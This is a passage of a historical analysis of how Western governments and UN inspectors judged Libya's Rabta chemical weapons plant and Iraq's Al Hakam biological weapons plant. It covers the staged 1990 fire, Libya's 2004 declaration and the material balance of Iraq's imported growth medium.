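Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, but the explanations are largely unrelated. The 1986 raid could account for the missiles, a plan for industrial independence for the machine shop, a harmless but corrosive product for the pipes, and national pride for the poor economics. A weapons plant would account for all of them. Officials meant this when they spoke of a package of indicators, and the reasoning is sound as long as nobody counts signs with a shared cause as independent evidence. Fear of another American attack, for instance, could produce missiles, secrecy and nervous guards, so those three together are not much stronger evidence than one alone.

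The *Gazette* article lists five features on which Western governments based their judgment: the heavy guard; the size, including roads and doors wide enough for loads such as missiles; an unusual arrangement of the production lines; a very secure system for containing toxic leaks; and a store of precursors suitable for weapons. But a note in the article, as GulfLINK reproduces it, describes buildings with a very large entrance, a reinforced floor and a heavy crane, and adds that many such features are apparently "perfectly normal for a pharmaceutical plant." The writer had discussed the layout of chemical plants with Julie Heng, a chemical engineer at Manchester University.

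If the note is right, much of what a photograph could show drops off the list, leaving the containment system and the precursors, which both bear directly on chemical weapons. Outsiders who had seen only the missiles and the desert had weaker evidence. In January 1989 American experts told the Germans that the complex held about 3,000 tons of chemicals that could be turned into poison gas. Precursors have civilian uses too, but Libya would have had to explain why a medicine factory that wasn't yet open needed so much of them.

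### Washington makes its case

The first public accusation came with hardly any evidence. In December 1987 an unnamed official called the construction "ominous." A State Department spokeswoman, Phyllis Oakley, said she had nothing new or specific (Los Angeles Times, *Chemical Weapons Plant in Libya Called 'Ominous' by U.S. Official*). A year later Oakley said Libya had established a production capability and was "on the verge of full-scale production" (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1988).

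That claim was too strong, or at least too early. On 26 January 1989 reporters learned from security sources in Bonn that the BND and the CIA had jointly concluded that Libya still lacked some of the technology it needed. Secretary of State George Shultz had made a similar point more carefully on 4 January, when he said that cutting off foreign expertise would delay production. Washington's public statements tended not to separate what the plant was for from how soon it could make weapons, so doubt about the date could look like doubt about the purpose.

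American diplomats meanwhile took talking points to governments around Africa. On 19 December, they gave them to Abderrahmin Ould Hadrami, director of African affairs at Mauritania's foreign ministry. He asked whether Washington knew that Libya had denied the charge and had offered to let foreign observers visit. One diplomat replied that the United States had evidence, and that Libya could easily hide the signs of weapons work before a visit. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Mauritania to the Department of State* (1988), the embassy judged that Hadrami was unconvinced but open to persuasion, and asked Washington for more to show him. His response seems reasonable to me, since he had been shown none of the evidence.

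Governments with their own intelligence services were easier to convince. Britain said on 4 January 1989 that it had "independent information" and no doubt about the plant's purpose. West German Finance Minister Gerhard Stoltenberg said on 16 January that his government had to assume part of the factory could make poison gas. A month later the government told parliament that Libya had built Rabta for that purpose. British and German agreement is better evidence than another American statement, but it is not wholly independent because allied intelligence services share reports.

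The dispute reached its height at the Paris conference on chemical weapons, from 7 to 11 January 1989. Governments had planned the meeting the previous autumn, largely in response to Iraq's use of gas. Shultz's speech named no country, although Stars and Stripes (1989) described Libya as clearly one of his targets. He made the case against Rabta in private, showing the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, intelligence that Washington had not previously shared with Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise to Investigate U.S. Stand on Libyan Plant, Shultz Says* reports that this took about ten minutes and that Shevardnadze promised an investigation. The conference had no power to inspect the plant and settled nothing about it. Several Arab governments were more concerned with linking any chemical weapons ban to Israel's reported nuclear weapons.

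### The political case for doubt

Diana Johnstone, a political writer in Paris, thought the timing was deliberate. In MERIP's *Behind the Chemical Weapons Campaign* (1989), she argues that the affair drew attention away from Iraq's documented gas attacks and America's own new chemical weapons, and that it let Washington steer its allies with intelligence nobody else could check. She quotes Alfred Mechtersheimer, a former army officer who sat with the Greens in the West German parliament, who complained that the government's report neither proved nor disproved its conclusion about Rabta.

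Earlier accusations gave such doubts some force. Zanders lists other Libyan sites that intelligence services or officials had named as chemical weapons plants, among them a nuclear research center at Tajura and an air base at Matan as-Sarra, near Chad. The BND had withdrawn its long-held assessment of Abu Kammash less than three months before the Paris conference. Zanders also writes that Washington recognized its own lack of credibility. In 1984, an American ambassador told Congress that some countries demanded a higher standard of proof because they took US accusations for Cold War rhetoric.

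But Johnstone's argument is mostly about why Washington spoke up, and a government can have selfish reasons for saying something true. She is also wrong that nobody else could check. The BND had reached its own view of Rabta by August 1987, and it had the building plans by late January 1989. Her complaint does hold for ordinary readers and small countries without spy satellites, who had to decide whom to trust.

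### What Libya offered in reply

Libya's foreign minister, Jadalla Azouz Ettalhi, denied on American television on 8 January that his country had ever planned to make chemical weapons. He added that even if Libya decided to make them, it lacked the know-how to do so in the very near future. American diplomats agreed that Libya couldn't make them without foreign help, so they were trying to cut that help off. His point about know-how didn't rebut the accusation, which concerned what foreigners were building for Libya.

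Six days after the Algerian health minister toured the factory, Syria's health minister and the head of an association of Arab pharmacists did the same. These visits show that Libya was willing to let in some friendly outsiders. Pharmacists would be well placed to judge whether a production line could make pills, but not whether another building could make mustard gas.

The press visit did Libya more harm than silence would have done. Libya admitted more than 200 journalists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Even Arabs Consider Him a Clown*. Paul Delaney of the *New York Times* recalls in *Crazy Qaddafi Déjà Vu* that the buses first took them the wrong way, to some Roman ruins. When they reached Rabta, they found military camps, missiles and thousands of civilians whom the government had bused in to show support. Officials gave press conferences until the sun had set, and the buses drove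 past the plant only after that. Con Coughlin writes in *Unstable Chemistry* (1989) that he saw mostly his own reflection in the tinted windows. The witnesses disagree about whether the buildings were lit. That night the government told the journalists to leave the country.

The visit confirmed that the missiles were there but did not establish what the plant made. Most reporters took it as a sign of guilt, and an innocent government would have had a strong motive to show them a pill press in daylight. But Coughlin's account gives some reason for caution. Officials sent him back to Rome on his first attempt to enter, despite promising that he needed no visa. They also presented American footage of an air battle as Libyan proof, with the CBS logo still on it. Officials who made these mistakes might have bungled an honest tour too. Delaney and Coughlin both thought the Libyans really feared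 another bombing, and that fear could explain some of the secrecy.

In late December 1988 Italy passed on Libya's offer of an inspection, and Washington rejected it on 30 December. Oakley objected that Qaddafi would choose the date of a single visit, and that Libya could easily make the plant look like an ordinary factory and quickly remove all traces of production, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. Rebuffs Libyan Offer for Chemical Plant Inspection*. A week later American diplomats pointed out a further problem to Algeria's ambassador, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria* (1989). Libya had promised to abide by whatever the Paris conference decided about inspecting chemical weapons facilities. That promise might have committed it to nothing, because the conference was not going to decide anything of the kind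 and Libya denied that Rabta was such a facility.

These were good reasons not to clear Libya on the basis of one visit, but weaker reasons to expect a visit to reveal nothing. Officials in the same government were saying that a weapons plant has a discernibly different design, and Libya could not have rebuilt the containment system overnight. It could have removed some equipment, and American sources said in early January that it was doing so. Chemical engineers with a few days inside might still have found damning evidence, though a clean report would have meant much less. Washington's refusal lost it some goodwill with governments like Mauritania's, which considered the offer fair.

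The question of who would inspect Rabta was more revealing than Libya's offer to open it. In March 1990 Treiki said that Libya was ready to open the plant to the United Nations. By then Washington believed production had started and wanted the plant dismantled, and it had just rebuked West Germany for proposing an international inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Despite Its Peace Overtures, Libya Still Tied to Terrorists* reports that in 1991 Qaddafi invited European diplomats to tour the site but refused to let them bring technical experts. The diplomats declined because, as one of them said, "We wouldn't know what we were seeing."

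Of all Libya's moves, barring every expert from the plant was the one an innocent government would have been least likely to make. Trade secrets or fear of spies might lead an innocent owner to limit what experts could photograph or sample, but they hardly explain a total ban after three years of insisting that the plant made medicine. The ban also fits what one envoy in Tripoli told the newspaper that year about the "aspirin plant": "Much of it is legitimate. There is a section which isn't." If he was right, a diplomat on a guided tour could have seen only real medicine production and wrongly concluded that the plant made nothing else.

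## The staged fire at Rabta and what Libya declared in 2004

Libya's tours of Rabta had not convinced Western governments that it was a medicine factory. In March 1990 Libya said that a fire had badly damaged the plant. The fire broke out on 14 March, a week after the White House refused to rule out an attack. By June the White House was calling the fire a probable hoax.

### From the threat to the retreat

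On 7 March 1990 the White House spokesman, Marlin Fitzwater, said that Libya had resumed making chemical weapons at Rabta, a charge Libya had denied the day before. US officials spoke of limited quantities of mustard gas and nerve agents. Asked about a military strike, Fitzwater said that Washington ruled nothing out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Libya Poison Gas Plant a Threat* (1990). But he mainly asked other governments to make sure that their firms were not sending chemicals to Libya, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Steps Up Efforts to Halt Libya Gas Plant* (1990) described as the main focus of American policy.

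US officials were also the first to disclose the fire, on the afternoon of 14 March. When Reuters reached Libya's news agency that night, a spokesman confirmed it and said Libya did not rule out Israeli or American sabotage, according to Smith and Tyler of the Washington Post.

On 15 March Fitzwater said that the US administration assumed the plant was not working, and ABC News reported that it had burned to the ground, according to JTA, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. On 16 March the White House and the State Department said that the damage was extensive and that "production is now impossible," according to a later Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Sees Possible Hoax in Chemical Plant Fire*. That same day, however, Fitzwater said that the damage was very serious but that he couldn't be certain the plant was finished, according to the Associated Press in the Roanoke Times' *U.S.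 Considers Libyan Factory Out of Business* (1990).

Libya blamed the United States, Israel and West Germany for the fire, and all three denied it. An unknown group in Cairo claimed responsibility on behalf of dissidents in the Libyan army. On 19 March Libya's ambassador to Italy said that a member of the factory's technical staff had apparently set the fire, which had caused "damage of great proportions." He said the culprit would be executed at the site of the fire. These accounts could be compatible, since a foreign service could have recruited a technician, but Libya produced no evidence for any of them.

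On the same day, Spot Image, a French company that sold pictures from the commercial satellite SPOT 1, disclosed that the plant was still standing, according to the Roanoke Times' *Libyans Detain Chemical Plant Fire Suspects* (1990). The company's spokesman said that the main structures did not seem to have been touched. The picture did show black traces, but they were on buildings apparently used for storage, about 800 yards from the main plant.

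In the last ten days of March an exile group, the National Front for the Salvation of Libya, alleged that Qaddafi had ordered the fire. On 30 March the US government backed away from its earlier position. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said it was reviewing the evidence, that Libya might still be able to make chemical agents and that a hoax could not be ruled out. In an April speech, Pierre Bescond, the president of Spot Image, said that the black areas in the pictures were "mostly paint." Other reports described large numbers of old tires, apparently moved to the plant. Terrill records that on 18 June Fitzwater said a hoax now seemed the most likely explanation.

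### Was the fire staged or exaggerated?

There is strong evidence that Libya exaggerated the damage, but the claim that it also lit the fire is an inference. Libya's ambassador described great destruction while satellite pictures showed the main buildings intact, and by the end of the month American officials had dropped their own claim of extensive damage.

The paint is weaker evidence than Bescond's certainty suggests. SPOT's pictures were far less detailed than those of American spy satellites, and Terrill notes that some people who worked with them doubted that the pictures could establish how much had burned. He suggests that French intelligence may have used Bescond to release something it had learned by other means. US officials, who had much sharper pictures but did not publish them, indicated that Bescond was right.

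A small real fire that Libya then exaggerated would explain much of the evidence. The blackened buildings were apparently storage buildings, and President Bush had told a radio interviewer that the plant contained highly inflammable chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Libya was also starting up a difficult plant after losing much of its foreign help, which is when an accident is most likely, so an accident a week after the American warning is more plausible than it first appears. Workers could have added paint afterward, once someone saw that the fire might be useful.

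But NTI repeats reports that convoys of trucks, presumably carrying chemicals, left the plant immediately before the fire and that the staff had been given an unexpected holiday. An accident would not explain these preparations. If the reports are true, somebody knew the fire was coming. The tires would also suggest planning if they arrived before 14 March, but none of the published accounts gives the date. NTI names no witness for the trucks or the holiday, and the exile group had reason to make Qaddafi look ridiculous. A staged fire is still the best explanation because it accounts for all the reports, while an accident would require rejecting some of them. The dates on which the trucks left and the tires arrived would help test this.

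### What Libya got from it

Most outsiders thought that Libya staged the fire to prevent an air raid like the one in 1986. NTI quotes an Italian official who called the fire "a self-provoked accident" to ward off another American attack. The exile group suggested that Libya also wanted an excuse to crack down on dissidents and a chance to go on making gas secretly in a plant that the world believed was out of use.

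No raid followed the fire, but Washington had spent early March mainly pressing suppliers, so Libya may have been guarding against an attack that nobody had ordered. The State Department kept up the pressure after the fire, demanding on 15 March that Libya dismantle the plant even though US officials thought it was out of action. Terrill thinks Libya may have slowed or stopped work at Rabta to make the damage believable, in which case the pretense also reduced the plant's output.

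For about two weeks after the fire, the government watching Rabta most closely believed that the plant was finished. The fire was aimed at people who had to judge the plant from above and from a distance, and who would look for smoke and blackened roofs. They also wanted to believe it. One Israeli minister said that he didn't know who was to blame, "but I'm glad it happened." A private company with no stake in the dispute published a correction after five days, and officials backed away from their claim 11 days later. Without the SPOT pictures, the public would have had only the word of governments, and in mid-March the American and Libyan governments agreed that the damage was severe.

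### A medicine factory again

In March 1991 Qaddafi announced that Rabta would start making medicines by June. He told other North African leaders that they could visit the factory or buy from it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspect ‘Medicine’ Plant to Open Soon*. That month US officials said they believed Rabta was still operating as a weapons plant. They pointed to new S-shaped concrete bunkers nearby, which they thought contained equipment for assembling chemical shells and bombs. A Defense Department official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Kadafi Building Chemical Warfare Facility, U.S. Says* that Libya was trying to protect its chemical weapons from what had happened to Iraq's in the Gulf War.

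The strongest evidence of civilian use came in October 1995, when Qaddafi held a ceremony at Rabta to open a pharmaceutical plant, a joint venture with Egypt's Nasr Companies for Pharmaceuticals that was to make medicines, detergents and cleansers. A foreign drug company can give far better evidence than a visiting health minister because its own people have to run the production lines and sell the product. But it can vouch only for the part of the site where it works, and Western governments did not accept that Libya had converted the plant. NTI cites a claim that weapons production restarted there in September 1996.

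Western governments were probably right about Rabta's past but wrong about its state in 1995. After the staged fire, they had little reason to believe Libya even when it told the truth. When Libya opened its weapons programs in 2003 and 2004, it said it had made mustard gas at Rabta in 1989 and 1990, closed the line late in 1990 and dismantled the equipment. American and British experts who visited in February 2004 found that equipment in an open-air yard on another part of the site. Its condition couldn't prove exactly when it was dismantled, but makes a restart in 1996 unlikely. Russia's foreign intelligence service had reached a similar conclusion in 1993. According to Hart and Kile, it reported that by 1992 sanctions had forced Libya to cut back its capacity and convert parts of more than one facility to making medicines.

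The 2004 visits also showed how Libya had hidden its mustard gas production. About two-thirds of the building was a hall for ordinary commercial drugs. The mustard gas line was behind a wall, with its own entrance and control room. When foreign supplies of an ingredient ran short, the Libyans made it in the drug hall and piped it through the wall, a connection an engineer could have found by tracing the pipes.

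Rabta became, at least in part, a weapons section inside a working civilian plant, much as the envoy in Tripoli had said in 1991. In 1989 it had seemed to be purely a weapons plant with a false label. Libyan officials claimed that the workers in the drug hall had known nothing about the weapons section. The senior American on the visits didn't believe this, since the line had run for more than a year. He thought the workers had known and had been too frightened to look.

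### Estimates against the declaration

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in February 2004 and submitted its full declaration on 5 March. It listed one inactivated production facility, two storage facilities and no filled munitions, according to OPCW's *Libya Submits Initial Chemical Weapons Declaration* (2004). Hart and Kile give the declared quantities as 23.62 metric tons of mustard gas and 3,563 empty aerial bombs.

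Outsiders can rarely compare their estimates with a state's own count. In 2005 the US presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction did so for Libya in its chapter *Case Study*. The last American estimate in the table below comes from that chapter, the Russian one from Hart and Kile, and the West German one from JTA.

| Date | Source of the figure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
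| March 1990 | American intelligence | About 30 tons of gas made so far |
| March 1990 | West German security sources | About 50 tons of mustard gas made since 1989 |
| 1993 | Russian foreign intelligence | A stockpile of 70 to 80 tons of chemical weapons |
| Before December 2003 | American intelligence | At most about 100 tons of mustard gas made |
| March 2004 | Libya's declaration | 23.62 tons of mustard gas held |

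The earliest American estimate was the most accurate. American analysts also said in 1990 that workers were filling weapons containers by hand, which the Libyans confirmed in 2004. Later estimates grew while the plant, by Libya's account, stood idle. US analysts based their estimates on how much Libya was able to produce and which precursors it could get, a method that tends to overestimate output when a factory has closed without anyone noticing.

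The 23.62 tons Libya declared is consistent with the analysts' estimate of "at most about 100 tons." The two figures also measure different things, since a state may have made more than it still holds. The Russian service had heard that Libya had destroyed about 50 tons of mustard gas but couldn't confirm it. Adding 50 tons to the declared stock gives about 74 tons, in the middle of the Russian range. This suggests that what the Russians heard may be right, but the Libyans told the visiting experts that they had never made as much as 25 tons.

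Claims about the plant's capacity were less accurate. NTI cites a report from the early 1990s that Rabta could make 10,000 pounds of agent a day, or about 4.5 metric tons. At that rate, the plant would have made Libya's whole declared stock in a little over five days.

But US intelligence had underestimated the bombs, estimating about 1,000 when there were more than three times as many. Libya had admitted to only 1,500 in October 2003. The rest came to light in February 2004, when Libyan officials took the visitors to a desert ranch known as the turkey farm, which Western intelligence had never heard of. It held more than 2,800 empty bombs, and another 742 were in a garage belonging to the head of Libya's weapons programs. The officials explained that in October they had not yet believed Qaddafi would go through with disarming. Empty bombs can be stored in an ordinary garage, which a satellite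 can't distinguish from any other.

Each bomb was designed to take 48 liters of mustard gas, so the declared stock would have filled only about 400 of the 3,563 bombs. An inspector doing a material balance would have to ask whether Libya had hidden some gas or had planned to make much more than it did. The equipment supports the second explanation. The American who led the visits thought its size and quality pointed to plans for a far larger stock, including nerve agents.

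Libya did hide some chemical weapons, though not on that scale. After Qaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities told the OPCW about a small additional stock that included artillery shells already filled with mustard gas. The 2004 declaration is therefore a good but imperfect check on the estimates.

The analysts had come closest to the truth on the precursors. Hart and Kile report that Libya declared more than 1,000 tons of one class of chemical weapon materials and about 2,000 tons of unscheduled precursors. The total is close to the 3,000 tons of convertible chemicals that American experts had described to the Germans in January 1989. The match may be partly luck, since Libya used some of its chemicals, lost others to leaks and probably bought more.

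### Why satellites helped little and purchases misled

The commission called American intelligence on Libya a success for the most part. The agencies had correctly judged that Libya had chemical agents and bombs and had made small amounts of sarin. But their work on the chemical and biological programs was more modest than on the nuclear one, and the commission attributed this partly to the limits of technical collection, such as satellite pictures. Few visible features distinguish a chemical or biological weapons site from any other plant, and dual-use purchases are harder to track.

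The nuclear program had no such protection once American intelligence had penetrated its supplier, the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In October 2003 several Western governments stopped the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The commission considered the seizure critical to Libya's decision to open its programs. That decision finally let outsiders count the mustard gas. Until then Libya had hidden the chemical program's true size, even though Rabta had been famous for 15 years.

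Analysts also often treated what Libya had bought as a measure of what it could do. The commission called this a fundamental error, because owning the parts doesn't mean a state can assemble them and make them work. It said collectors brought in a disproportionate amount of information about purchases, which may have led analysts to give purchases too much weight. Many technical analysts also knew too little about the scientists, industry and economy a country needs to produce weapons.

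The clearest example is nuclear. In 1999 the agencies judged that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015. In 2001, after learning of new purchases, they moved the date to 2007. Inspections showed that 2007 was unrealistic because Libya had made little progress with what it had. The agencies also estimated only when Libya could have a weapon, not how likely it was to have one by then, and a policymaker could easily miss the difference.

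Chemical purchases were misleading in the same way, because they were good evidence of what Libya intended but not of what it had achieved. Libya bought four machines for filling containers with mustard gas, but they were badly made and leaked when the Libyans tested them with water, so workers filled the containers by hand. Libya also bought corrosion-resistant equipment and ingredients for nerve agents, but its chemists never made more than small laboratory quantities of the agents.

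American analysts had long believed that Libya had at least a small biological weapons research program. The suspect sites that inspectors visited all had legitimate civilian uses. One Libyan official said that an offensive program had never got past planning and that Qaddafi had ended it before 1993 because he thought it too dangerous. Another official, who supposedly knew the details, would not discuss the program's purpose. The commission concluded that the assessment remained unconfirmed, and added that intelligence may have been scarce because there was no active program to find. Analysts can easily overlook that possibility when every suspect site looks like a good cover.

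### Turning the cover into a real factory

In July 2004 Libya asked the OPCW for permission to turn Rabta into a plant making medicines and vaccines for Africa. The convention allowed such conversions only if a state finished them by 29 April 2003. Libya had joined about nine months after that date, so the convention's rules would have to change first.

A US cable that the New Zealand news site Scoop republished as *Chemical Weapons Convention (Cwc): Rabta* describes the lobbying in The Hague over Libya's proposal. The United States, Britain and Italy helped Libya gather support, and 12 states sponsored the proposal when Libya submitted it on 16 July. African delegates stressed the need for medicines against AIDS and other diseases. France objected, and Germany said informally that it would rather see Rabta destroyed. A German delegate admitted that the plant was a dilemma for politicians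 at home because of the illegal exports that had helped build it.

Some delegations doubted that a change made to save one plant could count as technical. The OPCW's legal adviser was preparing to argue that it could, which would avoid a formal amendment to the treaty. The Executive Council recommended the change on 14 October, and on 30 November the member states approved the conversion on condition that the change took effect. The change took effect early in 2005, and any state that joins the treaty late can now ask to convert a weapons plant.

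The decision, OPCW's *Request by the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004), required that the converted factories be no easier to turn back into weapons plants than any other civilian facility. Libya also had to destroy the specialized equipment. This rule was hard to apply to the drug hall, where the Libyans had made an ingredient for mustard gas in ordinary reactors. The visiting experts believed the Libyans had used several of these reactors, but Libya admitted to using only one. A senior State Department official decided to accept Libya's word, so the others did not have to be destroyed.

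OPCW inspectors were to make systematic visits during the conversion and for ten years afterward. Libya had to finish the conversion within three years of the rule change, by early 2008. The factory was to make drugs and vaccines against HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis. In July 2007 Libya sent the OPCW plans for another installation at Rabta to destroy its mustard gas and remaining precursors. Two years later the gas was still in storage, and Libya was preparing to ask for more time.

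## Al Hakam: the animal feed plant that made anthrax

Libya controlled who could see Rabta until it gave up its weapons. Iraq lost that control after the Gulf War, when UNSCOM inspectors began visiting its factories. One was Al Hakam, about 60 km southwest of Baghdad, which Iraq had built to make biological weapons but now described as an animal feed plant. Inspections began in 1991, but Iraq kept to this story until July 1995, when it admitted that the plant had made biological weapons agents, including anthrax and botulinum toxin.

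Iraq claimed that Al Hakam made single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microorganisms, in this case mostly yeast. A producer grows the cells in fermenters, collects them and dries them to a powder. UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history of Iraq's weapons programs, puts the protein content of the Iraqi powder at 39 to 46%. Yeast can grow on brewery waste or on alcohols from a petrochemical plant, so the process suited an oil-rich country that needed poultry feed. Iraq had pursued it long before Al Hakam, approving a pilot plant at Al Taji in 1975 that was running by 1979.

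A plant that makes bacteria for weapons needs much the same equipment and skills as one that grows microbes for animal feed. In Iraq, some of the same people worked on both. Nasser Hindawi, a microbiologist, directed the feed research at Al Taji in the early 1980s. He told inspectors that in those years he had written to the ruling Ba'ath Party about the value of biological weapons in battle. He was briefly Al Hakam's director in 1992. Feed production could serve as a civilian cover for Iraq's biological weapons program, as pesticide production had for its chemical weapons program.

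### How a secret site became a feed plant

Iraq's order of 24 March 1988 called for an independent site for producing biological warfare agents. UNMOVIC thinks the decision probably came from the president's office through Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran both military industry and the security services. Iraqi engineers supervised construction, using fairly unskilled laborers and no outside contractors. The first production sheds were standing by the end of the year.

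The engineers also equipped the sheds from inside the country. The main fermentation line came from a veterinary laboratory at Abu Ghraib, which had bought it to make a vaccine, and another fermenter came from the feed pilot plant at Al Taji. The laboratory's director knew which organization was taking his equipment but not where it ended up. These transfers left no paper trail abroad, whereas Libya had left orders and freight papers across Europe. According to Iraq, the line was producing botulinum toxin by February 1989, and Iraq switched it to anthrax in the second half of 1990.

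In 1988 Iraq tried to buy bigger equipment, negotiating with a European manufacturer for 5,000-liter fermenters that it said were for single-cell protein. It gave the delivery address as Al Latifiyah, a site within a nearby petrochemical project, and planned to move the fermenters to Al Hakam later. UNMOVIC calls this "a convenient cover story" that kept foreign technicians away from the real site. The manufacturer couldn't get an export license, and the fermenters never arrived.

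So in 1988 Iraq told the animal feed story only to suppliers. Al Hakam had no civilian identity, because outsiders weren't supposed to know it existed. FAS's *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*, which summarizes UNSCOM's reports, notes that no available document from the time of construction identifies the plant as a purely civilian project. Iraq later claimed that it had meant to build one of the world's largest single-cell protein plants, but it couldn't produce any public announcement of one.

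Al Hakam survived the 1991 war with its main fermenters usable. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* reports that the bombing destroyed Salman Pak, an older site of the same program. That spring Iraq had to start declaring its weapons programs, and it replaced secrecy about Al Hakam with a civilian cover story. In May it declared the site as a place where staff were repairing old imported equipment to make vaccines or single-cell protein. By November it was calling the site a plant for enzymes and animal feed. Iraq says it destroyed its biological weapons and agents in the summer of 1991 without telling the inspectors, but it kept the plant and many of the people who had run it.

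### A working plant with little use for its fermenters

Between October 1992 and November 1994 Al Hakam produced about 20 tonnes of single-cell protein. The University of Baghdad's agriculture college tested some of its feed on chickens and found it satisfactory. From 1993 the plant also made 40 to 50 tonnes a year of a biopesticide, a powder containing insect-killing bacteria, which the Ministry of Agriculture distributed to farmers. From then on, the plant could have shown an inspector both a product and its buyers.

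The feed was real, but it hardly explained why Al Hakam had fermenters. Nearly all of the 20 tonnes was waste yeast from Iraqi breweries, which the plant's staff only treated and dried. By late 1994 the plant's own fermenters had grown about 150 kg of feed.

The biopesticide did use them, but it was a poor product. Researchers at Tuwaitha, the center that had developed it, found that samples from the summer of 1995 killed fewer than a quarter of the test larvae. Farmers had to apply the powder by hand, plant by plant, and complained that it blew away. Iraq said that a planned line making 500 tonnes a year would cover the running costs of the whole site, which implies that 50 tonnes covered about a tenth of them. Sanctions were partly to blame, since the plant lacked spare parts and the breweries had cut their output to a quarter. Poor commercial results are weak evidence that a plant makes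 weapons, as they were at Rabta.

UNMOVIC suspected Iraq's plans to expand the feed line were part of a deception meant to preserve the plant. Making feed kept staff practiced with fermenters and drying equipment, and it may have brought in some money. UNMOVIC also thought Iraq may have meant to make civilian goods at Al Hakam whenever it had no urgent need for weapons. If so, the plant was on standby for conversion and doing nothing forbidden when inspectors visited.

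### What did not fit

Richard Spertzel, who headed UNSCOM's biological team, thought the fermenters were far too small for an animal feed plant. He told the Christian Science Monitor that makers of single-cell protein don't bother with 2,000 or 5,000 liters and mostly scoff at anything under 100,000. In 1991 the largest fermenter at Al Hakam held 1,850 liters. Iraq could have argued that these were pilot lines, but even the 50,000-liter fermenter it planned was half of Spertzel's minimum. The site also measured three kilometers by six and had barbed wire, guard towers and a tire shredder at the gate, which a pilot line doesn't need.

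Iraqis also disagreed about why the buildings stood so far apart. Hindawi told inspectors that a requirement introduced after the war with Iran called for the spacing, but the head of the state organization that had designed many of the buildings said he knew of no such law. The Iraqis later explained that they had copied the layout of Muthanna, their chemical weapons site, where spacing made the buildings harder to bomb.

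The original plans for the animal house included expensive filters for incoming and outgoing air. Iraq said the filters were meant to stop animal diseases from spreading, but animals that only eat trial feed don't need such protection. A potential supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratory building, which Iraq denied. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, the Iraqis said that page of the drawings was lost.

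Iraq never installed the filters, and inspectors disagreed about what that meant. French and Russian inspectors argued that a biological weapons plant would need a sophisticated containment system to protect its workers. American and British inspectors thought Iraq wanted them to reason this way. Jonathan Tucker, who visited in February 1995, believed Iraq had deliberately put its workers at risk to avoid an obvious sign of illicit work.

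UNMOVIC's history suggests that both sides were partly wrong. Iraq had been willing to show that sign in its laboratory and animal house, since it had ordered the filters abroad and failed to get them because of the crisis over Kuwait in August 1990. But the engineers had specified no biological containment for the two ordinary industrial sheds where staff grew the agents, including anthrax, so a lack of containment was poor evidence of innocence.

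Inspectors also found that much of the equipment had come from Salman Pak, where Iraq admitted to military biological research. However, UNMOVIC's inventory shows that the main fermentation line came from the vaccine laboratory. The staff were a better indicator of a weapons program than the equipment, because most had transferred from Salman Pak, and the biological team there was now working together at a chicken feed plant. A country with few trained microbiologists might well employ them in a new civilian plant, but it seems less likely to move a whole team.

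UNSCOM also required monthly figures for raw materials, water use and quality control, and one inspector told the newspaper that the Iraqis' arithmetic was simply wrong. A poorly run plant might make similar mistakes, so the errors showed mainly that the records were unreliable.

Opinion on the biopesticide is still somewhat divided. Inspectors found that the bacteria lacked the crystals that kill insects and that the particles were light enough to float a long way downwind, which would be useful in a weapon but not on a field. They concluded that Iraq was using the line to practice for anthrax production. But incompetence could explain both defects. The Tuwaitha researcher blamed the missing potency on a fault in growing the bacteria, and the plant planned to make coarser granules after farmers complained about the dust.

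Iraq's deception in its purchases was harder to explain away. UNSCOM learned that Iraq had falsified an end-user certificate, which tells the exporting country where goods will go. The certificate said that a fermenter meant for Al Hakam was going to a different site run by a different organization. The owner of a feed plant has no obvious reason to lie about its address, and Iraq lied before there were any UN inspectors to deceive. The false certificate showed that Iraq had been hiding the plant, but it did not show what the plant had made.

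### Forty-two tonnes of growth medium

Iraq could build sheds and move fermenters without foreign help, but it bought its growth medium, the nutrients microorganisms grow on, from abroad. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, asked all UN member states for their records of dual-use exports to Iraq. The answers gave inspectors a figure that Iraq had not supplied.

In the autumn of 1994, according to FAS, UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned and tried to draw up a material balance of equipment and growth medium. A material balance subtracts what can be accounted for from what came in, to show how much is unaccounted for. The method works for anything counted on arrival, and a later section applies it to computing.

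According to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarizes a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of medium before 1991, and the monitoring team found 22 tonnes of it unused at several sites.

42 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes found = 20 tonnes to explain

Accounts from the time differ a little. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) gives a figure of 17 tonnes, perhaps because the count was still changing. Either way, Iraq had to explain a very large gap.

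Iraq said that hospitals had used the missing medium to grow bacteria from patients and diagnose their infections. This was plausible because hospitals do use growth medium and keep little trace of it afterward. In its *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), dated 10 April, UNSCOM rejected the explanation, finding the types, quantities and packaging all "grossly out of proportion" to what Iraq itself had said its hospitals needed. Iraq called the large order and the wrong package sizes a one-time mistake.

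If hospitals had used 20 tonnes evenly from 1988 to 1994, they would have consumed nearly three tonnes a year. A former inspector told the Christian Science Monitor that no hospital or diagnostic institute anywhere could use 20 tonnes in a lifetime. That comparison is slightly unfair, because Iraq was referring to all the hospitals in the country. The types of medium were better evidence than the tonnage. According to The Trench, Iraqi hospitals could not have used them for diagnosis, so even a much smaller purchase would have needed another explanation.

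Iraq also could not easily say that the medium had gone into the feed at Al Hakam. The plant's civilian lines ran on industrial leftovers and alcohols, and after its admission Iraq reported using only 185 kg of yeast extract for feed since 1991.

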